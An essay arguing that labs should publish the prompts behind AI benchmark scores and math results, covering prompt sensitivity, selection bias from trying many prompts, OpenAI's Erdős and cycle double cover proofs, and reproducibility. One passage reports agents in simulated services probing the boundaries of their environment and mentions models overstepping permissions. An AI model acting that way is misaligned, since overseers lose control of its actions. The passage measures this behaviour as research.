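Much of the benefit of a good prompt used to come from asking the model to think step by step. *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (Aali, Mohsin and colleagues, 2025) compared five prompting methods on six models and seven benchmarks. The standard prompt from HELM, a public suite of benchmarks, gave an average score of 60.5%. Putting the same instruction into a different format raised the average to 61.4%, and asking for step-by-step reasoning raised it to 66.2%. Two programs that searched for the best instructions and worked examples added almost nothing. When each model was tested with its best method, the ranking of the models changed on five of the seven benchmarks.

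Reasoning models are trained to write out their reasoning before they answer, so asking them to do so should help less. OpenAI's o3-mini, the only reasoning model in the comparison, gained 2.3 points on average, while the others gained between 4.8 and 12.6. But o3-mini gained much more on GPQA, where it went from 57.6% with the standard prompt to 66.6% with the same instruction in the new format, and to 68.4% with the best prompt. A grader that misread answers in the old format might explain much of this gain, since most of it came without any change to the instruction.

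In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) ran a larger test on reasoning models alone, giving eight of them 1,037 questions from the admission test for American law schools with three very different prompts. One contained little more than the question, another told the model it was an expert instructor and prescribed a method for eliminating wrong options, and the last allowed only a single letter as the answer. No model's results differed significantly between prompts on the full set of questions.

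| Model | Questions | Plain question | Expert instructions | Letter only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1,037 | 98.8% | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| QwQ-32B | 1,037 | 93.2% | 93.3% | 93.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 1,037 | 56.7% | 57.9% | 56.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 1,037 | 63.2% | 61.7% | 62.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 77 | 53.2% | 59.7% | 70.1% |

GPT-5 got only about 12 questions wrong, so no prompt could have improved its score by much. The two small models had plenty of room to improve, but their scores changed by no more than 1.5 points, which is better evidence that wording has little effect on reasoning models for this kind of question. The last row shows that a small test can mislead. The Llama-based model appeared to gain 17 points from the letter-only prompt on a separate 77-question exam, but the gain disappeared on the larger set.

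The perfect score in Ku's title comes from that 77-question exam. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking answered every question correctly with the plain prompt, but missed one with the expert instructions and three with the letter-only prompt. DeepSeek-R1 missed one with the plain prompt and none with the others. These differences could easily be due to chance, but they determine whether a lab can announce a perfect score. Readers of such an announcement would want to know how many prompts the testers had tried.

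Other tests on short-answer questions agree with Ku's. *Alvorada-Bench* (2025) gave 20 models questions from Brazilian university entrance exams in three prompt styles. No model's score changed by more than 1.6 points, and the score of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 changed by only 0.1. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) found that prompts had negligible effects on how well models predict events, with or without built-in reasoning, although two prompts made every model in one of its studies less accurate. According to *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (2025), detailed instructions that help GPT-4o can hinder the newer GPT-5. If so, testers who give every model the same template may still favour one of them.

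The exam studies each compared three sensible prompts, while the thermodynamics test compared 17 and found scores that spanned 18 points. The results probably differ partly because of the number and variety of prompts, and partly because of the models and subjects. For a strong reasoning model on exam questions, a lab's choice among ordinary templates probably changes the score by a point or two, as long as the grader can read the answers.

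### Agents

Agents have more chances to go wrong than models that answer one question, because an early misunderstanding can affect every later step. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and May 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The tasks came from GAIA, whose questions require searching the web and working with files, and from tau-bench, in which an agent handles requests from simulated customers under a company's rules. For each task, GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases that imitate real users, with typos, abbreviations and endings such as "latest census pls".

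Rabanser and colleagues divided each agent's accuracy on the paraphrases by its accuracy on the original wording. Most agents coped well when the researchers made tools fail at random or changed the data format, but they varied considerably in how well they handled paraphrases. The newest models were modestly better than older ones. A public dashboard from the same project, Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, lists 13 agents with ratios from 0.74 to 1.00. The agent with the lowest ratio solved 42% of the tasks in their original wording, which implies about 31% with paraphrases. For the most accurate agent, the ratio of 0.93 implies a drop from 83% to 77%.

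Those ratios are rough, because the airline test has only 26 tasks. Rabanser and colleagues also cap the ratio at 1, so it records losses from rewording but not gains. And they varied the user's request, while a lab that publishes its prompts would mainly disclose the standing instructions around it. Those instructions can matter less than the choice of model. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) compared coding agents built on two software frameworks, one with a system prompt of 350 characters and the other with 5,602. The long prompt led agents to search more, and the short one led them to write more scripts to reproduce the bug. The prompts' influence shrank as models became more capable, while changing the model within a framework moved the share of solved tasks by up to 51.5 percentage points.

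Wording seems to affect what agents choose to do more than whether they can do it. *Read and Ignore* (2026) placed agents in simulated public services and let them act freely. A Llama model produced a piece of work in 53% of runs under the original prompt, and in 80% to 100% under two rewordings with the same meaning. In an education scenario, a Qwen model stated that it needed an instruction in 60% of runs under the original prompt, in none under one rewording and in all under the other. One model probed the boundaries of its environment for about three turns per run under the original prompt, but almost stopped when the prompt was reworded. With only ten runs per combination, the exact percentages are uncertain, but the change from none to all is too large to be chance. Safety reports often include claims about such behaviour, such as how often a model oversteps its permissions, and a rate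 measured under one wording may not hold under another.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI measured

Labs have reported large gains from prompts on agent tests. In March 2025, Anthropic published a post about a "think" tool for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. As Willison noted, the tool only gives the model a place to write down a thought. On the airline part of tau-bench, the model's success rate rose from 37% to 57% when it had the tool and a prompt with examples of how to reason about customers' requests. A table in the post gives slightly different figures, with 33.2% for the model with neither, 40.4% with the tool alone, and 58.4% with both. By the table, the tool accounts for about 7 points of the gain and the prompt for the other 18.

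Anthropic wrote that prompt specifically for the airline tasks, so the score with it measures how well the model can do with tailored help. The test was also flawed, and Rabanser and colleagues left out 24 of its 50 tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in them. Even so, a reader who knew only that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had scored 57% might have thought it was far better than a rival that scored 40%, even though Claude itself scored about 40% without the prompt. Anthropic avoided this by reporting all the set-ups and printing an example of the prompt.

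OpenAI's *GPT-4.1 Prompting Guide*, from April 2025, reports a similar effect on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. OpenAI added three short reminders to the prompt, telling the model to keep going until it had solved the problem, to use its tools instead of guessing, and to plan before each step. OpenAI writes that these raised its internal score "by close to 20%", which could mean 20 percentage points or a fifth of the original score. The model solved 55% of the problems. If that score includes the full benefit of the reminders, the model would have solved about 35% without them on the first reading and about 46% on the second. The planning reminder alone accounted for 4%, and a better format for tool descriptions added another 2%.

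OpenAI published the full system prompt behind its best score. It is far longer than the three reminders and includes a warning that hidden tests will check the solution. A programmer fixing the same bug at work would not normally get this warning, and a rival model tested without it might score lower for that reason alone.

GPT-4.1 and the baseline Claude 3.7 Sonnet didn't reason before answering, so newer models might have less to gain. Anthropic has since added a note recommending the model's built-in reasoning over the think tool in most cases. But in the original test, built-in reasoning did only about as well as the tool without the prompt, and Anthropic didn't report results for built-in reasoning with the prompt.

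Some evidence suggests that newer models still benefit from better prompts. *Tau² Benchmark*, a blog post by the software company Quesma, reports that GPT-5-mini's score on a successor to tau-bench rose from 55% to 67.5% after the company rewrote the agent's rules as checklists. The full GPT-5 already scored about 97% on that test, so it had almost no room to improve. OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide* says the model should do very well "out of the box" but also mentions "significant gains" from following the guide's advice. So better prompts could still add 10 points or more to the scores of models released after early 2025, at least for smaller models on tasks with complicated rules. The newest models in any of these experiments came out in April and May 2026, and later ones may gain less.

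### The best of ten prompts

A lab can also benefit from wording without finding a better prompt. Suppose it writes ten equally good prompts for a 200-question test, each of which would score 60% over an endless supply of similar questions. On the actual 200 questions, the scores will differ a little because each wording happens to get different borderline questions right. Suppose the measured scores vary around 60% with a standard deviation of 2 points. We would expect this much variation if any two of the prompts gave different results on about 32 of the 200 questions, with neither prompt favoured.

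Suppose a lab tries ten wordings of a prompt, and the scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 60% and a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The highest of ten random draws from a bell curve lies about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean on average, so if the lab reports only its best score, the expected result is 60 + 1.54 × 2, or about 63.1%. Trying more wordings raises the expected best score further, but each extra wording adds less.

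| Equally good prompts tried | Expected best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% |
| 2 | 61.1% |
| 5 | 62.3% |
| 10 | 63.1% |
| 20 | 63.7% |
| 100 | 65.0% |

A three-point gain from a prompt's wording would be hard to notice. A test of 200 questions is only a sample of the questions the testers could have asked, so the score of a model with a true success rate of 60% has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 200), or about 3.5 points. A reader who sees a score of 63% with that standard error has no reason to suspect that the wording raised it.

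Picking the best prompt still matters, because it nearly always raises a score, while sampling error is as likely to lower a score as to raise it. If a rival's model takes the same 200 questions, an unusually easy set will help both models, so part of the sampling error disappears from the comparison, but the three points gained by picking the best prompt remain. If two models are equally good, the one whose lab tried ten prompts will on average score three points higher than the one whose lab tried one, and labs sometimes announce a new record on a smaller lead.

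Publishing the winning prompt would not reveal that it was the best of ten, since its text contains no trace of the other nine. It could even make the score look more trustworthy. If the prompt did better only because it happened to suit those particular questions, anyone who reran it on them would get about 63% again and seem to confirm the result. On new questions the expected score would fall back to 60%, but with only 200 of them, sampling error would hide the drop. It would take about 1,000 questions to bring the error down to 1.5 points, half the size of the three-point drop.

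An outsider with the winning prompt could also test several paraphrases of it on the original questions. If the paraphrases averaged 60%, the published score would seem to depend on lucky wording. This would not show that the lab had searched for a prompt that scored well, because a lab that tried only one could also have been lucky. Readers therefore need to know how many prompts the lab tried, and preferably how each one scored.

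The lab can end up in this position without bad intentions. Engineers routinely revise a prompt until the score stops improving, and programs can now do it for them. Thakur and colleagues write that these programs "search and discard", because they keep the best prompt and drop the rest. *ProSA* (2024), another study of prompt sensitivity, acknowledges that its findings could help people produce "cherry-picked evaluation reports".

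Labs can avoid most of the problem if they choose the prompt on one set of questions and report its score on another, because luck on the first set doesn't carry over. The search programs in the comparison by Aali and colleagues worked this way. But Aali and colleagues calculated the 6-point average gain and the new rankings from each model's best result among the five methods on the test questions, which brings back a little of the bias.

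The text of a prompt can expose other faults. In December 2025, Princeton HAL announced that it had removed one agent's results from its public *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard because the worked examples in the agent's prompt included questions from the test. Anyone who compared the prompt with the test could have spotted the overlap, but not from the score alone.

A lab may prefer a low score on a test for dangerous abilities. The lowest of the same ten results would average about 56.9%, and the lab could publish the prompt behind it just as openly.

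## The argument that a prompt contains little beyond its task

One argument against publishing prompts is that most of them contain almost nothing worth publishing. On this view, a capable model doesn't need special wording. The user states the problem and asks for a solution, and the model does the rest. The problem is already in the paper, so the prompt would add little more than "please prove this." Anyone who wants to repeat the experiment can type in the problem.

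If this is right, requests for prompts are left over from a time when models were weak and a clever phrase could make them much better. Wording now has little effect on how well strong reasoning models answer exam questions. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6*, a guide to the family of models that produced the cycle double cover proof, recommends writing shorter prompts that state each instruction once and leave out repeated examples. In a sample of the company's own tests of coding agents, shorter system prompts raised scores by roughly 10–15% and reduced the text processed by 41–66%. OpenAI adds that users of pro mode, a setting in which the model does extra work on a hard question, don't need to ask it to "think harder".

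No prominent researcher or lab appears to have made the whole argument in print. It is mostly an inference from reports of someone giving a model a problem and getting back a proof, such as OpenAI's remark that most of its October results came from a single prompt. The closest thing to an explicit statement is in the blog post *LLMs and Napkin Problems* (2026) by Pradipta Mitra, who has written papers on algorithms for wireless networks. Mitra describes the prompt behind OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture as "hardly more complex than 'Solve this problem please'". Mitra wasn't arguing against publication, and could make this remark only because the prompt was available.

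### The unit distance result

The disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May 2026 is the best case for the argument, because the problem was famous and OpenAI seems to have given the model no help with it. Erdős had conjectured that among n points in the plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows barely faster than n. OpenAI (2026) describes a general-purpose reasoning model with no scaffold for searching through proof strategies and no preparation aimed at this problem. The company was testing the model on a collection of Erdős's problems.

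Other accounts agree. In *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance*, Aaronson reports that his former student Lijie Chen "simply gave GPT the problem". The news report *OpenAI chatbot solves 80-year-old math problem, drawing praise from experts* says that OpenAI researchers Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke asked the model whether the conjecture was correct. In *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, a companion paper to the proof, Alon, Bloom and seven other outside mathematicians state that the model produced the mathematics "in one shot" and that people then improved the exposition with the help of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

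These accounts are not independent, since Aaronson and the nine mathematicians presumably learned about the prompt from OpenAI's staff. Aaronson also names a different model, GPT-5.5 Pro, where OpenAI refers to an internal one. "One shot" also doesn't mean that the model would succeed every time. After checking the proof, OpenAI measured how often its models solved the problem with different amounts of computing. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths* reports that the internal model succeeded only about half the time, even with the most computing. That is still a high rate for a problem that had been open for 80 years, and it means the result was not a fluke if OpenAI used the same short prompt throughout.

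After the announcement, Mitra tried to repeat the success on a smaller scale by giving GPT-5.5 two open questions from old papers on wireless networks. Mitra had the model rewrite the prompt to match the style and content of OpenAI's, but it solved neither question. We would expect this if the wording of OpenAI's prompt had contributed nothing, but the failure is weak evidence because the model and the problems were also different. Mitra guesses that the Erdős problem was closer to ideas the model had learned in training.

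### The cycle double cover prompt

OpenAI's prompt for the cycle double cover proof is about 700 words long, and less than a fifth of it states the problem.

| Part of the prompt | Words, roughly | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Task text | 130 | Definitions, the conjecture, and remarks on special cases |
| Standard for success | 100 | The assumption that a proof exists, and six kinds of result that don't count |
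| Managing the search | 330 | Nine rules for directing up to 64 agents |
| Persistence | 80 | Orders to keep going, including the eight-hour minimum |
| Web search | 50 | Permission to look up standard theorems, but not a solution, and an order not to answer that the problem is open |

The task text is unusually carefully worded. It specifies, for example, that two lines joining the same two points form a loop, that a network may consist of several separate pieces, and that a network with no lines needs no loops. A mathematician might add these remarks just to be precise, but someone replying to the commenter mNovak on the discussion site Hacker News suspected that they were added in response to false proofs in earlier attempts. If so, somebody improved the text by studying the model's mistakes, and the published version is the last of a series. OpenAI could settle this by releasing any earlier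 versions.

OpenAI then rules out ways of answering without solving the problem. Besides assuming that a proof exists, the model must not offer a proof for special kinds of network, a reduction to another unproved conjecture, or a computer check of all networks up to some size.

The rules for managing agents make up almost half of the prompt. The agent in charge must keep a register of approaches, grouped by mathematical idea, and move agents away from any that become crowded. If an approach gets stuck on a missing step that is about as hard as the conjecture itself, that agent marks it as blocked and reopens it only for a really new idea. Agents share ideas only after developing them separately. They must return something concrete, such as an equation or a counterexample, and can't dismiss a gap in the argument as "routine".

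OpenAI then adds five sentences telling the model to keep going, the last of which tells it to spend at least eight hours. The model finished in just under one hour, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem*. The instruction therefore didn't determine how long the model worked, though it may have kept the model from giving up early. The instruction not to answer that the problem is open has a similar purpose. Scientific American reports that many mathematicians have seen models try to avoid a hard problem by pointing to people's failed attempts.

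Andrew Sutherland, the MIT number theorist, told the magazine that most of the prompt is "scaffolding aimed at getting the LLM to actually put in the effort". By scaffolding he means text in the prompt, not the software around the model. His description fits the standard for success, the orders to persist and the ban on answering that the problem is open. It fits less well with the rules for managing agents, which mostly divide the effort among different ideas, much as the head of a research group does. mNovak thought the model should eventually be able to work out such strategies for itself.

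Apart from the task text, the prompt contains very little mathematics. Its most specific passage lists eleven things for agents to explore, including inductions, embeddings and "flow formulations". (A flow gives each line a direction and a number, so that the total entering every point equals the total leaving it.) The proof relies on a known theorem about flows, according to a check by Anthropic's Claude Fable that another Hacker News user posted. But flows are only one of the eleven entries, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom traces the proof's core ideas to a 1983 paper, so specialists already knew this approach.

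OpenAI's prompt is only a partial counterexample to the argument that a prompt contains little beyond its task. It contains a great deal beyond the task, but hardly any of it would help a person prove the conjecture by hand. Its length also doesn't show that the model needed all of it. Two of its instructions conflict, since OpenAI first asks for the strongest partial result if no complete proof survives and later forbids partial results. This could easily happen if someone assembled the prompt from older pieces without testing each one.

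Testers could find out which parts of the prompt mattered by removing one group of instructions at a time and rerunning the same tests, as OpenAI recommends in its guide. Nobody seems to have published such a test of the cycle double cover prompt, although the model is on sale. A Hacker News user estimated that 64 agents working for an hour at ordinary speed would produce $275 to $485 worth of output. At that rate, ten runs with the full prompt and ten with only the task text would cost between $5,500 and $9,700. So few runs could only detect a large difference, such as eight successes against one, but the dispute is about a difference that large. The testers would have to turn off web search, since the proof is now online.

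Until someone does this, the signs of what OpenAI believes conflict. It advises customers to keep prompts lean, but it used a long, repetitive prompt for its own showpiece. One Hacker News commenter considered the company's practice a better guide than its advice. Both may be sensible, though, because the advice is for everyday work, where a quick and fairly direct search usually gives the best value. A problem that has been open for 50 years may need a much broader and more persistent search than a model would run by default.

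### One problem posed four ways

A very short prompt can also contain a lot of help. The unit distance problem is a good example, because the companion paper discusses which hints would have led an expert to the solution. Here are four invented prompts for it, each with a little more help than the last.

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Bare statement | "Let u(n) be the largest number of pairs at distance exactly 1 among n points in the plane. Erdős conjectured that u(n) is at most n^(1+o(1)). Prove or disprove this." |
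| Direction named | The same, but ending "Disprove this." |
| Solution assured | The same, but ending "Disprove this. A complete disproof exists." |
| Proof sketch | As above, followed by "Treat the points of Erdős's square grid as complex numbers, replace these with the integers of larger number fields, and let the degree of the fields grow while the primes you use stay bounded." |

The expression n^(1+o(1)) means n raised to a power that approaches 1 as n grows. A number field is a system of numbers that extends the ordinary fractions, and its degree measures how far it extends them.

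The mathematician Timothy Gowers, who co-wrote the companion paper, describes an informal way to measure how hard a proof is, which also works as a measure of help. It uses the shortest series of hints from which an expert could reconstruct the proof, with length counted in bits, or yes-or-no choices. An expert without the hints could try every possible series, and there are 2ᵏ series of k bits, so Gowers suggests a measure something like 2ᵏ + t, where t is the time needed to complete the proof with the right hints. Each bit of help in a prompt can halve the number of possibilities left to search.

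Gowers argues that naming the direction gave the solver more than the one bit that a choice between a proof and a counterexample suggests, because most experts believed the conjecture. Gowers had thought about the problem a little and never considered trying to disprove it. Suppose a solver thinks the conjecture has a 5% chance of being false and divides 100 hours of work accordingly. It will spend 5 hours looking for a counterexample and waste 95 on a proof that doesn't exist. Changing "Prove or disprove this" to "Disprove this" shortens the prompt by two words, but all 100 hours now go to the counterexample. That is 20 times as many, so the hint is worth log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits.

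In the cycle double cover prompt, OpenAI also told the model to prove the conjecture rather than disprove it, but this probably gave away much less. A solver already 95% sure that the conjecture was true would have spent 95 of its 100 hours on a proof anyway, so the hint would give it less than a tenth of a bit of information. Depending on the problem, the same sentence can be anything from a major clue to almost worthless, and a reader who knows the field can usually tell which.

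Telling a model that a disproof exists doesn't tell it how to find one, but it can affect when the model gives up. Suppose that the approach that works is the 30th the model would try, and that the model has a 10% chance of stopping after each failure. It reaches the 30th approach with a probability of 0.9²⁹, or about 5%. If the assurance keeps it from stopping, it always gets there, as long as the computing budget lasts. People respond to this kind of knowledge too. After the disproof, Bloom and several colleagues used similar techniques to solve another of Erdős's problems, which Bloom had already thought about quite a bit. Smithsonian Magazine's *Mathematicians Puzzled Over a Famous Problem for 80 Years* quotes him as saying that once you know something might be possible, "you're willing to try a bit harder".

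OpenAI could not have known that the cycle double cover conjecture had a proof, so it told the model to assume one. A lab can do that with any open problem without contributing any knowledge. Another Hacker News commenter wondered whether OpenAI had also started a parallel run to look for a counterexample. If it had, OpenAI would just have paid to try both proving and disproving the conjecture, and the published prompt would make the human contribution look larger than it was.

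The proof sketch is based on hints from the companion paper. Gowers got one of them from his coauthor Will Sawin, who thought that an expert with that hint could make substantial further progress, but that completing the proof would probably still be more than an exercise. A model that completed the proof from the sketch would therefore deserve some credit. But the surprising idea, to use ever larger number fields on a problem about dots in the plane, would have come from whoever wrote the prompt.

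A model could return the same proof for all four prompts. The prompts behind the most and least impressive versions of the achievement differ by fewer than 40 words. The news report about Sawhney and Sellke's question suggests that OpenAI used something close to the bare statement, which is the most impressive version.

Even a bare problem statement can contain help, because somebody has to decide how to state the problem. A contest question might ask for the smallest number with some property. If the testers rewrite it for a proof checker as "prove that the smallest such number is 12", they give away the answer in the task text itself. In other cases, stating the problem is a substantial part of the work. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses language models to improve computer programs step by step, and four mathematicians, including Terence Tao, tried it on 67 problems. Understanding AI points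 out that people first had to turn each problem into something a program could optimize. A prompt that contains only the task might therefore still include the results of weeks of human thought.

### Hints and earlier attempts in practice

Hints can make up for a weaker model. Understanding AI reported that soon after OpenAI's announcement, Xiao Ma, a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Michigan, found that GPT-5.5 could also disprove the unit distance conjecture when given a small hint. Assuming that GPT-5.5 could not look up OpenAI's proof, a public model with a hint had done what OpenAI's internal model did without one. If a lab had announced Ma's result without mentioning the hint, readers would have concluded that the public model was about as good at mathematics as the internal one.

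The effect of a hint depends on the model. *HintMR* (2026) found that small language models did substantially better on mathematics problems when they worked through an ordered series of hints than when they got only the problem. *MathAdv* (2026) found that hints in prompts for writing Lean proofs improved the results of two general-purpose models from DeepSeek, but made two versions of Goedel-Prover, a model specialized in formal proofs, considerably worse. The specialized models may rely more on patterns of formal proof that they learned in training, and advice in ordinary language may interfere with these. Readers who find a hint in a published prompt would therefore have to rerun the model without it to see whether it made a difference.

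A prompt can also contain the results of earlier work on the same problem. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) tested language models on randomly chosen conjectures from mathematical research. In the second of several passes, the model received the conjecture, its context and a previous attempt, including candidate lemmas and a description of the remaining gap. The researchers told it to treat this attempt as untrusted notes, to check any claims before using them, and to work on the smallest promising lemma still missing. They also told it not to stop just because the problem was labelled open, much as OpenAI did in the cycle double cover prompt.

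A model that solved a conjecture in the second pass would have started from notes containing a partial solution. If the model wrote those notes in an earlier pass, the proof is its own work, though it took more computing than it appears. If a mathematician wrote or corrected them, the proof is a collaboration. The second-pass instructions would be the same in both cases, so readers would need to see the notes as well.

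### What readers learn from an empty prompt

The best answer to this argument is that an almost empty prompt is easy to publish, and readers can't know it is almost empty until they see it. If releasing a prompt would take a lot of work, it probably contains more than its task. Labs may have other reasons for secrecy, such as commercial value or security, but those reasons apply to prompts with substantial content.

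Even a very short prompt can tell readers a lot. A lab that claims its model worked alone is claiming that the prompt contained no key lemma, sketch, notes from earlier attempts or hint about the direction. If the complete input was "solve this problem please", publishing it would show that the model received none of this help, and hardly any other prompt would support the claim better.

The cycle double cover prompt contains little mathematics, but it helps show where the proof's ideas came from. Bloom complained that OpenAI's paper doesn't cite the 1983 paper that contains the core ideas, and doubted that the model had come up with the strategy independently. The Decoder quotes his view that models usually start by finding and reading all the related papers. Without the prompt, readers might also have wondered whether somebody at OpenAI had pointed the model to the 1983 paper, but the prompt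 contains no reference to it. If the older work influenced the proof, the model must have learned of it in training or found it during the background searches that OpenAI allowed.

In 2016 the computer scientist Henry Yuen proved a theorem about games whose players share entangled quantum particles. It concerns how quickly the players' chance of winning falls when they have to win many copies of a game at once. Yuen later tried GPT-5.5 on a stronger version, which was still open, without making much progress. A month after that, OpenAI announced a proof. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen is pleased that the proof starts from where the 2016 paper left off, and finds the reasoning document that came with it "interesting but opaque".

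Yuen tried the test that the argument recommends to outsiders, which is to type in the problem and see whether the model solves it. When that fails, the reason may be that OpenAI had a better model, used far more computing, or told the model to begin with Yuen's paper. A published prompt containing only the problem would rule out the last explanation. Yuen, and anyone else with a favourite open problem, would also learn that spending weeks on better wording is pointless.

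It is better to let readers see the prompt even when a lab says it gave the model only the problem, because the lab's idea of "only the problem" may differ from a mathematician's. OpenAI's staff might well regard some 330 words about managing agents as routine instructions that don't count as help, and they might think the same of "Disprove this". People can honestly disagree about what counts as help. If the lab's description is accurate, readers who already trust it would learn little from the prompt.

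### One template and a list of exceptions

Labs can object that this reasoning works for one famous proof but not for thousands of runs. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems before the October release. If nearly all of the prompts were the same apart from the problem, publishing every one would mostly repeat the same text.

In that case the lab can publish the template once, together with the task texts and a list of the runs that departed from the template. The task texts should be included because a paper gives the theorem that the model proved, which may not be what the lab asked for. Even 4,000 task texts, each as long as the one for the cycle double cover conjecture, would total about 520,000 words, or roughly 3 megabytes of plain text, which is about the size of one phone photo.

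*Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* gives the full prompt for the second pass and then says that the prompt for the third was almost identical, apart from the description of the material provided. Readers lose very little by getting that one sentence instead of a page of near-repetition.

OpenAI may already work from a template. The cycle double cover prompt begins with the label "Current task statement", and the rule against looking up a solution refers to "this exact conjecture or benchmark", although the problem isn't a benchmark. Both phrases make more sense if OpenAI wrote the text for many problems. But other passages fit only this conjecture. The list of results that don't count mentions covers in which some lines are used more or less than twice, and the list of errors to check for includes faults that occur only in arguments about loops. If there is a template, it seems to have several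 blanks that someone must fill in for each problem. Any of them could contain a hint, so the lab would have to publish everything it inserted, not just the problem statements.

Readers would most want to see the list of exceptions. It should include every run in which the model got a hint, notes from an earlier attempt or additional instructions. A program could compile most of it by removing the inserted text from each stored prompt and comparing the rest with the template. The list might be short, but important results are more likely to be on it, because people put more effort into famous problems. OpenAI has already acknowledged one such exception, its partial result on the Riemann hypothesis, which did not come from its standard procedure.

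## What it takes to reproduce a result besides the prompt

If a lab published its template, every task text and a complete list of exceptions, outsiders would have most of the words it gave the model, but they often still couldn't reproduce the result. What else they need depends on what they are trying to do, because people use "reproduce" for three kinds of check:

- A rerun repeats the lab's own setup, with the same model, prompt, scaffold, settings and grader.
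- An independent test looks for the same finding with a different setup, usually with new prompts and software and sometimes with new questions.
- An output check examines what the model produced, without running the model at all.

A rerun requires the lab to share more than any other check does, but it supports the narrowest claim. Suppose a lab reports 61% on the invented science test, and an outsider using the whole setup gets 60%. This is good evidence that the lab reported what its setup produces and that the score wasn't an unusually lucky run. The model may still be worse at science than readers would infer from the score. If the worked examples in the prompt included some of the test questions, as they did for one agent on Princeton HAL's leaderboard, the model would have the same advantage in the rerun.

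An independent test needs access to the model and a clear statement of the claim, but little else from the lab. If an outside tester's prompt and software also give about 61%, the result probably doesn't depend on the lab's choices. A different score is harder to interpret. Epoch AI, for example, couldn't explain the ten-point gap between its score and Anthropic's on GPQA Diamond.

An output check requires only the output and a way to judge it. Outsiders can confirm that an answer is correct, but they can't tell how often the model finds a correct answer or how much help it had. Computer-checked proofs are the clearest case. Leech and colleagues link to an example in which someone outside OpenAI reran the check on the company's quasi-Riemann proof without needing the model. Output checks also work for benchmarks, since anyone with the 800 transcripts from the invented science test could regrade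 every answer.

Checking one output can require checking others. In another October result, OpenAI's model proved that no algorithm can decide, for every equation built from whole numbers and unknowns by addition and multiplication, whether it has a solution in fractions. The 62-page proof depends on two other new results from the same release, and Leech and colleagues described both as unconfirmed.

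### Models that outsiders can't run

Both a rerun and an independent test require access to the model, and providers withdraw models quickly. In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, Sarkar (2026) audited an evaluation of how consistently open models can list the rules and conditions in a prompt. Sarkar ran the tests through a commercial provider between May 30 and June 11, 2026, and tried to reach the models again on August 17. By then, the provider had withdrawn ten of the fifteen models named in the study, in two batches on June 16 and July 15. The ten included four of the eight models in the main table, one of which had come second.

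Sarkar concludes, correctly, that nobody can run the study again as specified. But the models were open, so anyone can download their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Someone with enough hardware could probably still run most of them, though on different machines and software. Outsiders can't do this with closed models. Sarkar cites two researchers, Johnson and Obradovich, who could no longer resubmit the prompts from their own published study after OpenAI withdrew its model text-davinci-003.

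A model can also change while its name stays the same. Sarkar requested each model by name and couldn't verify which weights produced the responses, so an unannounced update would have looked like random variation. A lab that wants others to rerun a test should therefore give the exact model version and the date of the test.

Sarkar had saved 293 raw outputs and could recalculate most of the findings from them after the models were gone. The recalculation also revealed several weaknesses in the original analysis. For example, the bottom of the ranking was stable, but the top two models each kept their places in only 68% of simulations that redrew the sample of prompts. Sarkar writes that half the paper would be "unfalsifiable" with only summary tables.

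Outsiders can't rerun a result if the lab never releases the model, as with OpenAI's October results. Even if the lab releases the model later, they may not be able to reproduce the result, because the model customers get can differ from the one the lab tested.

In December 2024, months before releasing its early reasoning model o3, OpenAI announced that the model had scored over 25% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI had compiled with OpenAI's funding. No other model had passed 2%. When Epoch AI tested the released o3 in April 2025, it got about 10%. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used a better scaffold, more computing power or a different selection of problems, since the two tests drew on versions with 180 and 290 problems. OpenAI had also tuned the released model for speed and everyday use.

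At least four things may therefore have contributed to the 15-point gap, and outsiders couldn't tell how much each mattered. OpenAI had not necessarily misreported anything, and its December chart included a lower figure for o3 that was close to Epoch AI's. But most people remembered the 25%, and nobody could buy a model that reached it under Epoch AI's conditions. These scores are now out of date. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of that model, reports 98% on Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath.

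### Why outputs vary at temperature zero

The same model and prompt can give different text on two attempts. Models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. Answers to the same prompt often vary even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the most probable token.

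The reason is rounding. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it starts with 1,230 and adds 4, it gets 1,234, which it rounds back to 1,230, and the same happens when it adds another 4. If it adds the two 4s together first, it gets 1,238, which it rounds to 1,240.

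*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025 by the AI developer Thinking Machines Lab, attributes the varying order of addition to batch size, the number of requests that a server handles together. To keep the hardware busy, the software splits up its sums differently for small and large batches, so the last digits of a user's result depend on how many other people are using the service. If two tokens are almost equally probable, that can change which one ranks first, and the rest of the answer then builds on a different token. Many people had assumed that the order varies because thousands of small processors work in parallel and finish at unpredictable times, but when the company multiplied the same two tables of numbers on a parallel processor 1,000 times, it got exactly the same result each time.

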